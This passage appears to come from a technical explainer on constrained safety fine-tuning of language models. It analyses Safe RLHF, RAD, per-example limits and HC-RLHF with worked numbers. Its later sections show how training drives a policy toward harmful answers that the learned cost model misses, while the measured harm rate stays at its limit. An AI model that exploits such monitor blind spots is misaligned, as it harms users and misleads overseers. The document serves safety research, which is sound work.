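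If the limit b on average cost is 0.1 and costs range from 0 to 10, a policy could give the worst possible answer to every question about poisons and still meet the limit, provided those questions made up only 1% of the prompts. The limit does guarantee that at most a share b/s of responses have a cost above s, which is 2% for s = 5. This bound no longer holds if safe answers can have negative costs. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and the other 10% have a cost of 9, the average is zero, which is the limit Safe RLHF uses. A steeper barrier doesn't help, because policies with the same average cost have the same margin.

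Limiting the cost of every possible response would solve this, but an ordinary language model can't meet such a limit exactly, because it gives every response some positive probability.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, compares the policy's cost with the reference's at each quantile, such as the cost that 95% of responses stay below. Ideally, the policy's cost would be no higher at any quantile. To make this trainable, RAD adds up the gaps at the quantiles where the policy is better and requires the total to reach a set value. A developer can give the upper quantiles more weight. RAD produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF, including on a benchmark outside the training data, and its helpfulness was competitive.

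However, the total ignores quantiles where the policy is worse. Suppose 99% of the reference's responses have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 5. A policy with 99% of responses at 0 and the rest at 50 improves by a total of 0.99, although its worst responses have ten times the cost. Its average cost also falls, from 1.04 to 0.5. Putting more weight on the upper quantiles gives less credit for the ordinary responses but still doesn't penalize the bad ones. The total worsening here is 0.01 × 45 = 0.45, so a limit below that would rule this policy out.

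### A limit for each example

Hounie and colleagues started from a Llama-7B model that followed instructions helpfully but did not refuse harmful requests. They minimised the KL divergence from this model on ordinary instructions, while requiring a standard refusal to be likely enough on each unsafe prompt and unlikely enough on each safe one.

Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises as long as that example exceeds its limit. A squared penalty on violations helps the method handle a non-convex problem. In a relaxed version, an example may exceed its limit, but with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. This keeps a mislabelled example's multiplier from rising forever.

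On test data, the average constraint value among the worst 5% of examples was 0.09, compared with 0.31 with a limit on the average and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The next table shows how the models behaved. The win rate compares each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the starting model, after correcting for length.

| Constraint | Refusals on harmful prompts (BeaverTails) | Harmless answers (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Win rate |
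|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average, loosest limit | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average, tightest limit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Each example | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Each example, slightly relaxed | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |

The tightest limit on the average made the model as safe as separate limits did, so the only benefit of separate limits was a win rate 3.8 points higher. The refusal figures also err on the high side, because they include any answer that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

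Hounie and colleagues had earlier trained the model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k. The separate limits changed the distribution of constraint values on the training examples, but on held-out examples the distribution was almost the same as with the other methods. They then built a new training set from BeaverTails, keeping only examples on which at least three annotators all agreed. The good results therefore come from data they chose after the method had failed on another dataset. In a separate test on general preference data, the limits increased by 5% the share of training pairs that the model ranked correctly, but produced no gain on test pairs.

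Each multiplier is tied to one training example, so a new prompt has no multiplier. Whether the model behaves safely on that prompt depends on how well the network generalises, which the optimisation theory does not cover.

### Testing the finished policy

HC-RLHF measures behaviour on new prompts directly. The program first sets some prompts aside. It then trains with a Lagrange multiplier under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold. The finished policy answers the m held-out prompts, and the program computes an upper bound on its expected cost,

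average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the accepted risk of error. If the bound is above the threshold, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the measured average has to be at least 0.10 below the threshold.

Under the theorem, the probability that the program returns a policy over the limit is at most δ. This bound holds regardless of how training went, so a developer could apply the same test to a policy trained with a barrier. But it assumes that the held-out prompts resemble those in deployment and that the measured average is normally distributed.

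The normal approximation is poor when harm is rare. Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand, and the limit is one in two thousand. A test with 1,000 prompts produces no harmful answers 37% of the time. The measured average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the policy passes, even though δ = 0.1 should cap the chance of wrongly passing it at 10%. The paper mentions Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't need normality, but with 1,000 prompts it can't certify any harm rate below 3.4%. An exact binomial test would need about 4,600 prompts with no harmful answers to certify the limit of one in two thousand.

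Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. If a developer trains ten unsafe policies and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy. But every policy it trained passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In single runs with Llama-3.2-3B at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's by 55% to 30% for helpfulness and 46% to 29% for harmlessness.

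These results depend on what the cost scores mean. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to place the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at zero, but HC-RLHF trains its cost model on comparisons alone. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the training does not tie that boundary to zero. The test can therefore certify an average score below zero without showing that the answers are acceptable.

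### When the cost model misses harm

A barrier on a learned cost has a more general version of this problem, because it limits the score rather than the harm itself. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which studies learned simulators used for planning, distinguishes between a cost that omits a hazard and one that includes the hazard but underestimates it. In either case, a policy can have a positive margin and still cause harm.

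Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model is too sensitive to particular words. It classed one answer as unsafe even though the answer contained a refusal to help and a warning that social engineering was dangerous. For the same reason, it can miss harmful answers that don't contain those words.

In the running example, suppose the cost model catches nine in ten of the reference's unsafe responses. The reference then produces a detected unsafe response with probability 0.045 and a missed one with probability 0.005. Both have a reward of 2, but the missed one has a learned cost of zero. The multiplier λ shrinks the weight of the detected response by a factor of e^(−λ/β) but does not change the weight of the missed one.

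At β = 0.5, the weights of the safe response, the refusal and the missed response are 4.43, 0.35 and 0.27, which add up to 5.06. To meet the limit of 0.10 on the learned harm rate, the detected response must have a ninth of that total, or 0.56. The missed response then has a probability of 0.27/5.62 ≈ 0.049, so the true harm rate is 14.9% even though the learned rate is exactly 10%. One in three of the trained policy's harmful answers goes undetected, compared with one in ten of the reference's.

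With a weaker KL penalty, the reward favours the missed response even more:

| KL weight β | Detected harm | Missed harm | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.9% | 14.9% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 49.7% | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 89.5% | 99.5% |

A log barrier would keep detected harm slightly below 10% but would not limit missed harm. Missed harm would remain a problem even with a much better cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier that missed only 1.5% of unsafe answers, but with that miss rate and β = 0.1, missed harm would still reach 87%.

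### Reducing the cost model's errors

The table shows that the KL penalty limits how far training can magnify a blind spot, which is another reason to keep the penalty alongside a barrier. But the penalty protects only against answers that are rare under the reference model, and catastrophic Goodhart can still occur at a small KL divergence when the reward is heavy-tailed.

A developer could also set a stricter threshold. HC-RLHF's pessimistic constraint and ZO-LBPG's allowance for error both do this in effect, but they correct for sampling error, which, unlike a blind spot, shrinks with more data. In the example with β = 0.5, lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the true harm rate from 14.9% to 6.3%. Even a threshold of zero leaves it at 5.4%, slightly worse than the reference's 5%.

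To choose a margin that covers the blind spot, the developer needs to know the size of the error on the trained policy's responses. The chi-squared bound from the discussion of anchors can estimate this from the error on the reference's responses. For the policy at β = 0.5, the estimate is 0.093, and a margin that large would use up nearly the whole threshold.

An ensemble scores each response with several cost models and uses the highest score, so a harmful answer gets through only if every model misses it. If three models each missed 10% of harmful answers independently, the ensemble would miss only 0.1%. At β = 0.5, missed harm would fall to 0.05%, but at β = 0.1 it would still be 58%. Models trained on the same labels, however, would probably miss many of the same harmful answers. Using the highest score also adds false alarms. If each model wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, again independently,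 the ensemble would flag 14%.

Fresh human judgments of the current policy's answers can reveal harmful answers that the cost model misses, as training makes them common. If 4.9% of answers are harmful and missed, a sample of 100 contains at least one of them more than 99% of the time. But the program has to retrain the cost model on the new labels. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a counterexample with one safe action and one unsafe action that earns more reward. The learned cost is zero for both. The program measures the real cost and raises the multiplier on the learned cost after every violation. The multiplier grows forever, but the policy stays unsafe because the penalty for both actions is still zero.

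Safe RLHF retrained its cost model in each round, while ZO-LBPG uses human judgments of every batch instead. Both still depend on people recognising harm, and Safe RLHF's crowdworkers often disagreed about which answer was safer. Rare failures are also hard to find. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, a 95% chance of finding at least one example takes about 30,000 judgments.

### Whether training itself has to be safe

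Staying safe throughout training means giving up some helpfulness. In its language-model test, ZO-LBPG gained less helpfulness than a primal-dual method that often broke the safety limit. This tradeoff may not be worthwhile in ordinary fine-tuning, where developers usually discard the intermediate policies.

Chen and colleagues argue that people may evaluate, inspect or deploy policies from the middle of a training run. Convergence to a safe policy does not protect people who read harmful answers during training, including the evaluators in ZO-LBPG.

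Milosevic and colleagues distinguish "safe exploration", where every policy must satisfy the constraints, from "safe convergence", where only the final policy must. They count alignment fine-tuning and training in simulation as safe convergence, so C3PO allows unsafe policies during training. They still see a practical reason to stay within the limit throughout, because a policy that reaches it too early or oscillates around it may get stuck in a poor local optimum or end training in violation of the limit.

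Their classification seems right for most preference training. When reward and cost models score the answers on a company's own servers, an unsafe intermediate policy harms nobody unless it leaks. The developer can train with a Lagrange multiplier, choose a checkpoint and test it on fresh prompts.

The case for safety during training is stronger when the policy affects people or systems before training ends. A model might learn from conversations with real users, so every update is in effect a deployment. It might also practise using tools on live accounts, where a harmful action can't be undone. A sandbox removes some of this risk, unless training depends on real users' reactions.

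Even then, a limit on the average is weak protection. Suppose the limit allows 10% of responses to be harmful. ZO-LBPG's language-model test used 300 updates, with 1,536 responses per update (1,024 from the current policy and 512 from perturbed ones). A run of that size could produce about 46,000 harmful responses without any policy exceeding the limit. To protect the people who read them, a developer would need a much lower limit or a filter on each response before anyone sees it.
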